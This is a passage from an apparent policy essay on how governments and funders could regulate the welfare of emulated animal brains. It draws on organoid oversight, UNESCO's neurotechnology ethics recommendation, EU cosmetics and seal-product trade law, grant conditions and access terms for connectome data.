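The closest current effort concerns neural organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. In November 2025 nearly 70 people from the United States, Europe and Asia met at Asilomar to discuss them, according to Stanford Medicine Magazine's *Considering assembloids and organoids*. They included scientists, ethicists, lawyers, journal editors and patient advocates. The conference report, Stanford's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, appeared in 2026.

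An organoid can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, and laboratories have kept some alive for nearly two years. Researchers also join several organoids together and transplant them into animals. Today's organoids are unlikely to be conscious, according to the report, because they lack the links between thalamus and cortex that consciousness in mammals seems to require. They also have no senses or body unless a researcher transplants them. These reasons for doubt would not apply to an accurate emulation of a whole mouse brain, which would include the thalamus and cortex and could receive sensory input from a virtual body.

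Stanford identifies several gaps in existing oversight. University committees review projects one at a time, as researchers apply, so nobody tracks the combined progress of all the laboratories. "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done," one working group said. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and they ask researchers only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the tissue. Several participants doubted that the society had the expertise to judge sentience. The American national academies write a report only when somebody pays for one. Oversight is also mostly national, although laboratories in many countries do the research.

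The participants wanted an international system that would track publications, conferences and funding for signs of new capabilities, hold regular discussions, write practical guidance, advise local ethics committees, and consult the public. They suggested watching for sentience by comparing organoids with animals whose abilities scientists already know and by looking for signs such as sustained rhythmic activity. They also proposed that certain combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger a compulsory ethical review.

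Triggers might suit emulation even better, because a developer knows exactly how many neurons its model has and which inputs they receive. For example, a rule could require a review of any model with more than 100,000 neurons and working pain receptors. Monitoring should also cost less, because the field is so small that two or three staff could probably follow everything it publishes.

Seven working groups arrived at similar design principles. They wanted open proceedings, members from outside science, and authority spread across regions so that Western countries wouldn't dominate. The system should respond quickly to new findings, tolerate uncertainty and have several sources of funding. It should also be "simple, light touch, not bureaucratic", because scientists would resent anything more burdensome.

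Light oversight gives laboratories little reason to leave, but the preference for it also reflects who attended the meeting. A leading organoid scientist helped organise it, and the patient advocates said they didn't want research to slow down. Ethicists also attended, but organoids that may be sentient have no relatives to represent them.

The participants left open most of the questions that would determine how countries compete. They did not decide whether to create a new body or use an existing one such as the World Health Organization (WHO), who would choose its members, or what would happen if regions disagreed. They generally preferred guidance to binding rules. Several groups suggested that journals, funders and professional societies could require compliance, but nobody worked out the details. Some regions promote monkey research while others are banning it. The report recommends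 accommodating these differences while setting common ethical minimums, but it doesn't specify the minimums, which would be the hardest part to negotiate.

In *The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) name ethics dumping among the field's governance problems and recommend graded regulation and stronger international coordination. Hamilton (2025) reports for NPR that the bioethicist Insoo Hyun, who has helped draft every version of the ISSCR's guidelines, thinks the field may eventually need government oversight as well as guidelines.

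The Asilomar report recommends spending two to three more years drafting guidelines, setting up monitoring and designing a permanent organisation. Britain is working on a smaller scale. In October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* announced that regulators, funders and researchers would write British guidance together, probably including a shared understanding of sentience in organoids. The plan covers organoids connected to computers but apparently not emulations without living tissue. However, the alliance includes the government unit that regulates animal experiments, so its definition of sentience might later influence how officials treat an emulated mouse.

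### Proposals for emulation and artificial sentience

Emulation researchers have principles but no enforceable rules. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework*, which is open to public comment, covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. It states that people must decide who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing before the technology matures. The framework's summary calls for safety reviews and accountability but names no signatories, inspectors or penalties. For now, researchers who ignore it probably risk only embarrassment, which can matter in a field where most people know one another.

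Butlin and Lappas (2025) propose principles for organisations whose research might produce conscious AI. Such an organisation should try to build conscious systems only if this would help to understand consciousness and prevent mistreatment. It should proceed in stages, avoid overconfident public claims, and share its findings except where they would help irresponsible developers to build such systems. For emulation, this exception would be a reason to withhold some connectomes, since careless laboratories can download any that are published.

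The broadest agreement in a neighbouring field is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which the 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that it isn't legally binding, although it addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments. UNESCO describes neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. That would include recording from a human donor's brain, but it doesn't seem to include recordings from mice or a running emulation, which no longer interacts with anybody's nervous system.

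Governments agreed on the text quickly. According to Inserm (2026), the French medical research institute, member states received a first draft in September 2024, and 160 experts met for five days the following May to negotiate the wording. They approved the draft unanimously, according to The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025), and adoption followed within six months. Governments agree more easily on a text that binds nobody. But a later revision could add a sentence on software models of nervous systems, and a government that wanted to legislate could then cite it.

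Thomas Metzinger wants a global moratorium until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. The word "knowingly" could exempt many emulation developers, since someone who believes software can't feel doesn't knowingly risk creating consciousness. A ban that listed the animals whose emulations it covered would avoid this problem.

Supporters of a ban on artificial sentience argue that a government can lift it once people understand the subject better, whereas an industry that already depends on sentient software would be hard to shut down, as factory farming is. The public may support a ban. In a survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 69 per cent of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI.

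A long ban would have drawbacks even if everyone obeyed it. Emulated animals could not replace living ones in painful experiments, and emulations that might have had good lives would never exist, which matters on some views of population ethics. Some supporters of a ban would therefore also consider banning only the creation of artificial suffering. For emulation, this could mean leaving out the pain system, as Sandberg suggested, though an emulated mouse without pain might still feel fear or hunger.

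### Whether a ban would push the work into hiding

The usual objection to a ban is that careful developers would obey it and leave the work to careless ones, who would continue in secret or in another country. A ban could also discourage honesty. If a developer suspected that its model had begun to feel, it would have a reason not to investigate, tell anyone or treat the model better, because any of these might suggest that it had broken the ban.

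Supporters can reply that secrecy makes research harder and less rewarding, because a hidden laboratory can't advertise for staff, publish its results or show a video to investors. He Jiankui had prepared publicity for his experiment because fame was part of what he stood to gain. A ban that only slowed the work would still serve Metzinger's aim of gaining time. But this reply is less convincing for a company that could quietly sell an emulation's work, and it doesn't apply to a state with a secret budget. The Soviet Union hid a far larger biological weapons programme for years.

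A well-designed ban could reduce the pressure to conceal accidents. American pilots generally escape a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional breach of the flying rules to a system run by NASA. A law on emulation could similarly protect developers that report signs of sentience and follow an agreed plan of care.

How much work would move or continue in secret also depends on the animal. Anyone with a graphics card can run the public fly model, so a ban on fly emulation would be largely symbolic. But very few organisations could secretly pay for a mouse connectome, so a ban on mouse emulation might hold until somebody published one. It would then be about as hard to enforce as a ban on fly emulation. A moratorium that allowed laboratories to map mouse brains and release the files would therefore become hard to enforce.

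### What an inspector would have to see

Countries that would all prefer strict standards still need some assurance that the others are applying them. An inspector would first have to find the computer running the emulation. The largest processors draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, so the few needed for a mouse emulation would use roughly as much electricity as three or four kettles. The thousands needed for a human emulation would draw 5 to 15 megawatts, which would show up in a data centre's contracts and power bills, but so would any other large AI project.

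Next, the inspector would have to find out what the computer was running. This would require the model file, the code, and evidence that the processors were running that file. An honest developer could provide all this. The inspector could then compare the model's wiring with published connectomes to see which animal it copied. The match would be less obvious if the developer had altered or trimmed the model.

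Inspectors could find it easier, in one respect, to check the treatment of an emulation than that of a laboratory mouse, because software can record every neuron in an emulation, including those that carry pain signals. With a live mouse, they can only watch the animal and infer what it feels. An inspector would want the neuron records, the number of copies, the speed and length of each run, and a log of every time someone edited, restored or deleted a copy. If each of an emulated mouse's 70 million neurons fired once a second and each firing took eight bytes to record, the complete neuron records would grow by about 48 terabytes a day.

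A developer could instead save the starting state and all the inputs, so that an inspector could rerun a few randomly chosen parts. This would take much less storage, but rerunning a painful experiment might cause the pain again. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, all else being equal.

Finally, the inspector would need to know that no other copy was running elsewhere in worse conditions. Visiting one building can't establish that.

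Embryo research is much easier to check than emulation research would be. Embryos are scarce, since they mostly come from patients at fertility clinics, and each one has paperwork. An embryologist can see roughly how old an embryo is, and nobody can copy it or send it electronically to another country. Breaking the 14-day limit takes at least 14 days. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed would live through a day in under 15 minutes, and its owner could delete it before an inspector arrived.

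Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest a way to limit this extraordinary power. A digital inspector would have full access to a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else, so companies would keep their trade secrets. The inspector could be open source so that everyone could check how it worked.

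Bostrom and Shulman offer this as a possibility for a future with artificial general intelligence, and several problems remain. A company could show the inspector a decoy machine, unless the hardware could prove what it was running. If the inspector had forgotten its reasons for accusing a company, the company could not contest the finding, although the inspector might seal the evidence for a judge. Countries would have to agree on what counts as a crime. A government could shelter anyone by refusing to admit the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman also acknowledge that wider use of cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

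For the next decade or so, an agreement would probably have to focus on the stages of research that people can see. Mapping a mouse brain would occupy many electron microscopes for years, and only a handful of companies make suitable ones. Governments could license such projects, require a record of who holds the files, and make it safer for staff to speak up. In 2021, with the He Jiankui case in mind, a WHO committee recommended a confidential way to report suspect gene-editing research. He's American acquaintances might have been more willing to talk if they had had such a channel. A similar one for emulation would cost far less than searching every computer.

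## Rules that reach across borders: market access, funding and control of data

A government that can't persuade others to sign a treaty still decides what companies may sell on its territory and what its research grants pay for. Its laboratories may also hold data that foreign developers need. It can use all three to influence how people in other countries treat emulations.

### The ban on cosmetics tested on animals

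Politicians can be reluctant to raise welfare standards if they can't keep out cheap imports from places with lower ones, as A-LAW's *The trade in Seal Products and the WTO* (2023) observes. A market-access rule deals with this by holding foreign and domestic products to the same standard. The European Union's cosmetics rules are the best-documented example of such a standard for experiments.

According to the European Commission, the EU banned animal testing of finished cosmetics in 2004 and of ingredients in March 2009. These bans alone might have moved the tests abroad, but the EU also banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals. The sales ban applied from March 2009 for most tests and from March 2013 for the most complex ones, such as tests for harm to reproduction. The EU kept to the 2013 deadline although scientists had no full replacement for those tests.

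Officials can enforce the sales ban without visiting foreign laboratories, because every cosmetic sold in the EU must have a file of safety evidence. The European Commission's *Communication on the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013) explains that this file must list any animal tests by the maker or its suppliers, including tests for foreign regulators. A company breaks the sales ban if it relies on the results of a forbidden test to show that its product is safe, but not merely by performing the test abroad.

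This distinction reached court after three companies had run animal tests outside the EU in order to sell in China and Japan. Their trade association argued that the ban didn't apply to such tests. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products* (2016) reports the ruling that a country may bar the product if the company uses the results to prove its safety in the EU, wherever the tests took place. A company can therefore still test a cream on rabbits for a foreign regulator and sell it in Europe, as long as it proves the cream's safety there another way.

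*Continuing Animal Tests on Cosmetic Ingredients for REACH in the EU* (Knight, Rovida and colleagues, 2021) covers the 419 files in the EU's chemicals register that gave cosmetics as a substance's only use. The files contained 2,180 animal tests, about 88 per cent of them from before 2009. After 2009, tests for eye irritation, skin irritation and genetic damage fell by about 90 per cent. Tests for acute poisoning fell by about half, and tests for harm to reproduction rose by 4 per cent.

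The large falls were in tests for which laboratories had alternatives without animals. The ban was not the only cause, since the EU also made about €238 million available for research on alternatives between 2007 and 2011. But the ban gave companies a reason to develop and use them. A government that wanted to end painful experiments on emulated mice might similarly have more success if it also funded other ways to answer the same questions.

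The ban has two large gaps. Knight and colleagues found that 63 of the cosmetics-only substances had gone through a total of 104 new animal tests after the relevant deadline. Companies did most of these tests to comply with REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, which requires safety data to protect factory workers. The EU's chemicals agency ordered the German company Symrise to test two ingredients used only in sunscreen, and the EU General Court upheld the order in 2023 (*Case T‑656/20* concerns one of the ingredients). Symrise appealed to the EU's highest court, according to Citeline's *Symrise Appealing REACH Animal Testing Mandates To EU High Court*.

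The other gap is that most cosmetic ingredients also go into other products, such as detergents. The register held more than 2,700 files on such ingredients, and a company may rely on animal tests done for the other use. In June 2026 the Commission published the *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026), which might eventually close both gaps, though a roadmap doesn't change the law. A welfare standard for emulations could avoid both gaps by naming the experiments it forbids, whatever product they are for. If the standard covered only drug research, a company could run the same painful experiment to test a pesticide.

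### What China did

China had required animal tests on imported cosmetics since 1989. Humane Society International, which campaigns against such tests, estimates that the tests used from 50,000 to more than 120,000 rabbits a year. European companies that sold in both China and Europe had to pay for tests in China whose results they couldn't use at home.

Since 1 May 2021 China has waived the tests for most ordinary imported cosmetics if the importer has a safety assessment and a certificate of good manufacturing practice from its own government. Exponent (2021), a consultancy, noted that Britain, France and Germany could already issue these certificates but the United States could not. In July 2026 China's regulator announced further exemptions. According to Cisema, another consultancy, they cover hair perms, some hair dyes and ordinary products with new ingredients, but not children's cosmetics.

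The EU ban may have contributed to this change by giving European companies a reason to lobby in Beijing. That would be an unusual form of the Brussels effect, because the rule would have spread through companies lobbying a foreign government. The European Chamber's *Cosmetics Animal Test* (2021) attributes the waiver to 14 years of work by the Chamber's members. But the Chamber, which represents European businesses in China, was advertising its own success, and its campaign began about two years before the first sales ban took effect. Chinese officials may also have had their own reasons. Even if the EU ban did cause the change, the waiver came 12 years after the first sales ban, so a welfare standard for emulations might not influence a permissive country soon enough to protect the first emulated mice there.

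### Seals and public morals

A country that bars imports on welfare grounds may have to defend itself at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2009 the EU banned the import and sale of seal products, largely because of public disgust at the way hunters killed seals. It made exceptions for traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and for small culls to manage fish stocks. Canada and Norway complained to the WTO.

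WTO members must give similar products from all other members the same access to their markets, and must treat imports no worse than domestic goods. The wording of the seal ban treated every country alike, but the American Society of International Law's *Sealing the Deal* explains that almost all of Greenland's seal products qualified for the indigenous exception, while most Canadian and Norwegian products did not. In May 2014 the Appellate Body, which then heard WTO appeals, found that this difference in effect was enough to breach the rules.

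The EU could still justify the seal ban under an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals". The Appellate Body accepted that the ban qualified, which established that concern for animals can be a legitimate reason to restrict trade. Canada had objected that the EU tolerated similar suffering in its slaughterhouses and in hunting on land. The judges replied that a government need not treat all similar moral problems the same way. By this reasoning, a country could protect emulated mice without first abolishing factory farms.

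The EU still lost on the last step, which requires that even a measure protecting public morals not discriminate arbitrarily. The WTO's *EC – Seal Products* (2021) records that the indigenous exception failed this test. The EU had done nothing to reduce suffering in indigenous hunts, where seals also suffer. The exception was worded loosely enough to let in products from hunts that were really commercial, and the EU could have done more to help Canadian Inuit use it. The EU kept the ban, but in 2015 it dropped the exception for culls and required indigenous hunters to consider the animals' welfare.

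A welfare rule for emulations could fail in the same way if it favoured some countries' developers. For example, a government might bar products developed through painful experiments on emulations but exempt its own companies when they worked for its army. A foreign company that had done the same experiments would then have a strong complaint.

The government would also have to show that its citizens see the treatment of emulations as a moral issue. The EU could cite decades of public concern about seals, but it would have less evidence of concern about emulated mice. A law that already restricted the same experiments at home would help. The Appellate Body did not decide whether a country may act on moral concern about events wholly abroad. It noted that the seal ban addressed the morals of Europeans who bought the products. The safest emulation rule would therefore restrict what people buy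 inside the country and not claim general authority over foreign laboratories.

### What a country could bar

Of the products of emulation research, drugs would fit the cosmetics model best. A company that wants to sell a new painkiller has to send regulators evidence that it works, and they could refuse evidence from emulations treated below the standard. But the company might use emulated mice to choose the most promising compound, show that it works in ordinary trials, and leave the emulations out of its application. Regulators could require companies to disclose every emulation experiment in a drug's development, though they would have trouble checking the disclosures. They would also find it harder to withhold an effective painkiller from patients than a new face cream from shoppers.

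An emulation sold as software would be downloaded across the border without passing through customs, but a government could still forbid companies to sell it or use it commercially. Inspectors could examine the file to find out, for example, whether it included a working pain system, but they could not learn from it how many faulty versions its makers had run while building it. A sales ban would also do little about a file that anyone could download free.

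The hardest case is a cloud service, where the emulation stays abroad and customers see only its answers. The WTO's agreement on services has a public-morals exception too. Global Risk Insights lists a dispute between Antigua and the United States as one of only two public-morals cases before the seal ruling. Antigua complained that American law kept its online gambling companies out of the market. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the laws protected public morals, but it faulted them because the United States seemed to let its own companies take remote bets on horse races. So a country could probably bar a foreign emulation service if it also barred domestic ones. It could enforce the ban by fining business customers or making banks refuse payments, as the United States did with illegal gambling sites.

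None of this affects a company that uses an emulation's results only internally, or an army that never sells them. Small countries also have less leverage, since a developer that would change its methods to keep European customers probably wouldn't do so just to keep Icelandic ones.

### Conditions on grants and publication

Research funders can set conditions that apply wherever the work takes place. Karatzas (2022), a European Commission official, explains that Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, does not fund activities that every member state prohibits, or activities in a member state that prohibits them. Under the Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), work done outside the EU must also be allowed in at least one member state. Applicants must confirm this themselves, and officials can request supporting documents, such as an opinion from an ethics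 body in an EU country.

For EU-funded work outside the EU, the most permissive member state thus sets the limit. Horizon money could pay for painful experiments on emulations in Singapore as long as one member state allowed them. If all 27 banned them, the funding rule would extend the ban to EU-funded projects worldwide without new legislation.

The Commission also applies a code against ethics dumping. In 2018 it became the first funder to adopt the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, since renamed the TRUST Code. Schroeder, who led the drafting, argues that funders are well placed to prevent ethics dumping because researchers have to accept their conditions. Under the code, which covers animals as well as people, researchers should follow their home country's welfare rules where local ones are weaker. But the primate laboratories in Shanghai are hardly resource-poor,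 and an emulation on rented processors isn't an animal experiment in the ordinary sense.

The code's adopters are mostly funders, universities and publishers. TRUST (2018) thanks Sanofi, Roche, Novartis and other drug companies for their advice, but none of them appears on its list of main adopters. Codes don't guarantee good conduct even among those who sign them. Andanda, one of the drafters, writes in *Why values* that ethics dumping "continues to surface in new forms" despite all the rules.

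Journals can refuse papers. The publishers Nature Portfolio and SAGE have adopted the code, and many journals ask authors of animal studies to name the committee that approved the work. An emulation study usually has no such committee, but editors could ask how many copies the authors ran, what they exposed the copies to and whether the model included a pain system. These questions would take little effort to answer and would apply to researchers in every country.

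These conditions bind university scientists because their careers depend on grants and papers. Eon, however, gets its money from investors and announced its fly emulation in a video and blog posts. A company would have to meet the same conditions if it accepted a Horizon grant, and might have to follow a university's rules if it worked with one, but it can choose to do neither. Its investors could write welfare conditions into their contracts, though they would have little reason to unless they cared about emulations or feared a scandal.

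### The fly map that anyone can run

Funders have more influence over brain maps, because few organisations can afford to make one. A funder could set a condition that applies to every developer who later uses the map, including private companies, but only if it does so before the data become public.

The map of the male fruit fly shows how quickly control disappears afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the wiring of the fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that the map has 166,700 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports that it has 125 million connections and took a decade of work led by the Janelia Research Campus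 in Virginia. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour at the equivalent of 44 years.

Janelia's fruit fly brain data are free to everyone. Pinheiro (2026), in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*, reports that the licence lets people copy, change and sell the data as long as they credit the source. The complete table of which neurons connect to which is about 1.1 gigabytes, smaller than many film files.

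Within weeks, hobbyists had connected versions of the fly's nervous system to Doom, fighting games and programs that trade Bitcoin. One hobbyist put it into Minecraft. That project's code drops every connection with fewer than five synapses, which leaves about 6.3 million links between neurons, and compresses the result to roughly 23 megabytes. Each neuron is a simple leaky integrate-and-fire unit, like those in Eon's model. The add-on includes the resulting wiring diagram, so anyone who installs it no longer needs Janelia's servers.

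The hobbyists did nothing wrong, and models this simple may well feel nothing. But if researchers later concluded that better fly models could suffer, Janelia could not recall the map. The licence has no welfare conditions, and adding some now wouldn't bind people who already have copies.

### Terms for a mouse or human map

Whoever makes the first map of a whole mouse brain will hold both the images and a far smaller table of connections. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would fill about half an exabyte, or 25,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which is too much for anyone to copy unnoticed. A mouse brain has perhaps 1,700 times as many synapses as the fly's nervous system, so if the table grew in proportion, it would take up about 2 terabytes and an employee could carry it out on a portable drive.

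The owner of the map could let anyone look up individual neurons online but give the full table only to approved users. A person who could look up 1,000 neurons a day would need about 190 years to copy all 70 million, though 190 people could do it in about a year. Most anatomists studying a particular circuit would never need the full table.

An approved user could sign a contract with terms such as these:

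- Get a welfare review before running the whole network.
- Keep the table, and any model built from it, on named computers.
- Log every run and let an auditor read the logs.
- Pass a model on only to someone who accepts the same terms.
- Pay a fixed sum for each breach.

Medical researchers already work under similar contracts. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, vets researchers and has most of them analyse the data on its own cloud platform. A human brain map might reveal the donor's memories or illnesses, so it would probably need restrictions like these anyway, and adding welfare terms to them would take little extra work.

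But a contract binds only the people who sign it, not someone who obtains a leaked table. In the United States, copyright doesn't protect facts, so the owner might have to rely on trade-secret law. People could also avoid the terms once another group published a second map, though the cost of mapping a mouse brain could delay that for years.

Restricting access to the map could seriously harm open science. Small laboratories, students and scientists in poor countries gain most from free data, and some of them would give up if they had to apply for it. Independent groups could not easily check published results, which matters in a field where companies make claims like Eon's. Public funders often require laboratories to share their data, so they would need to change their policies. A company that owned the map might also use welfare as an excuse to keep out competitors. An independent committee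 that had to answer applications within, say, 30 days would reduce some of these problems. The owner could also publish parts of the map that nobody could run as a whole animal, such as the retina.

Controlling access to computing power is more promising for regulating human emulations than mouse emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain takes 5–10 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) and a human brain about 10,000. A law could require cloud companies to identify anyone renting enough processors for a human emulation and ask how they plan to use them. A threshold low enough to catch mouse emulations would also catch a huge number of ordinary customers.

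### A company that rents computers abroad

Suppose that a company with private investors and 20 staff emulates mice to test painkillers. Its home country forbids painful experiments on emulations without a licence, so the company rents seven processors in a permissive country and runs the experiments there. At an invented price of $5 an hour for each processor, this costs $840 a day.

| Rule | Does it reach the company? | Reason |
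|---|---|---|
| Home law covering computers in the country | No | The processors are abroad |
| Home law covering whoever controls an emulation | Yes | The directors and staff live there |
| Market-access rule | Partly | Only some customers need the results for approval in the strict country |
| Grant conditions | No | It takes no public money |
| Journal rules | No | It doesn't need to publish |
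| Access terms for the mouse map | Yes, if the map isn't public | It signed a contract to get the data |
| Checks by cloud companies | Barely | Seven processors look like any other small job |

How far a welfare law reaches depends mostly on its wording. Many countries already prosecute their own companies for bribing foreign officials, and a welfare law could be written to cover companies' experiments abroad in the same way. Inspectors couldn't enter the foreign data centre, but they could read the company's accounts, question its staff and require it to keep its run logs in the home country. To escape such a law, the company would have to move its directors and engineers too, and some of them might refuse to go.

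The company might set up a foreign subsidiary to own the emulation. The law could cover subsidiaries the company controls, but it would be harder to apply if the founders sold the subsidiary to a friend abroad and then bought its results.

The market-access rule would then matter more. A drug company that used those results to apply for approval in the strict country would have to show how the emulations were treated in the experiments. A company that used the results only to choose a compound might never mention them, and the rule wouldn't apply to a company that sold drugs only in permissive countries.

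If the mouse map's owner found out that the original company had passed the data to the friend, it could sue the company. A court in the strict country could order the company to pay damages, but it could not make a foreign data centre delete the files. If the founders emigrated, obtained a leaked copy of the map and sold only to customers in permissive countries, none of the rules in the table would stop them.
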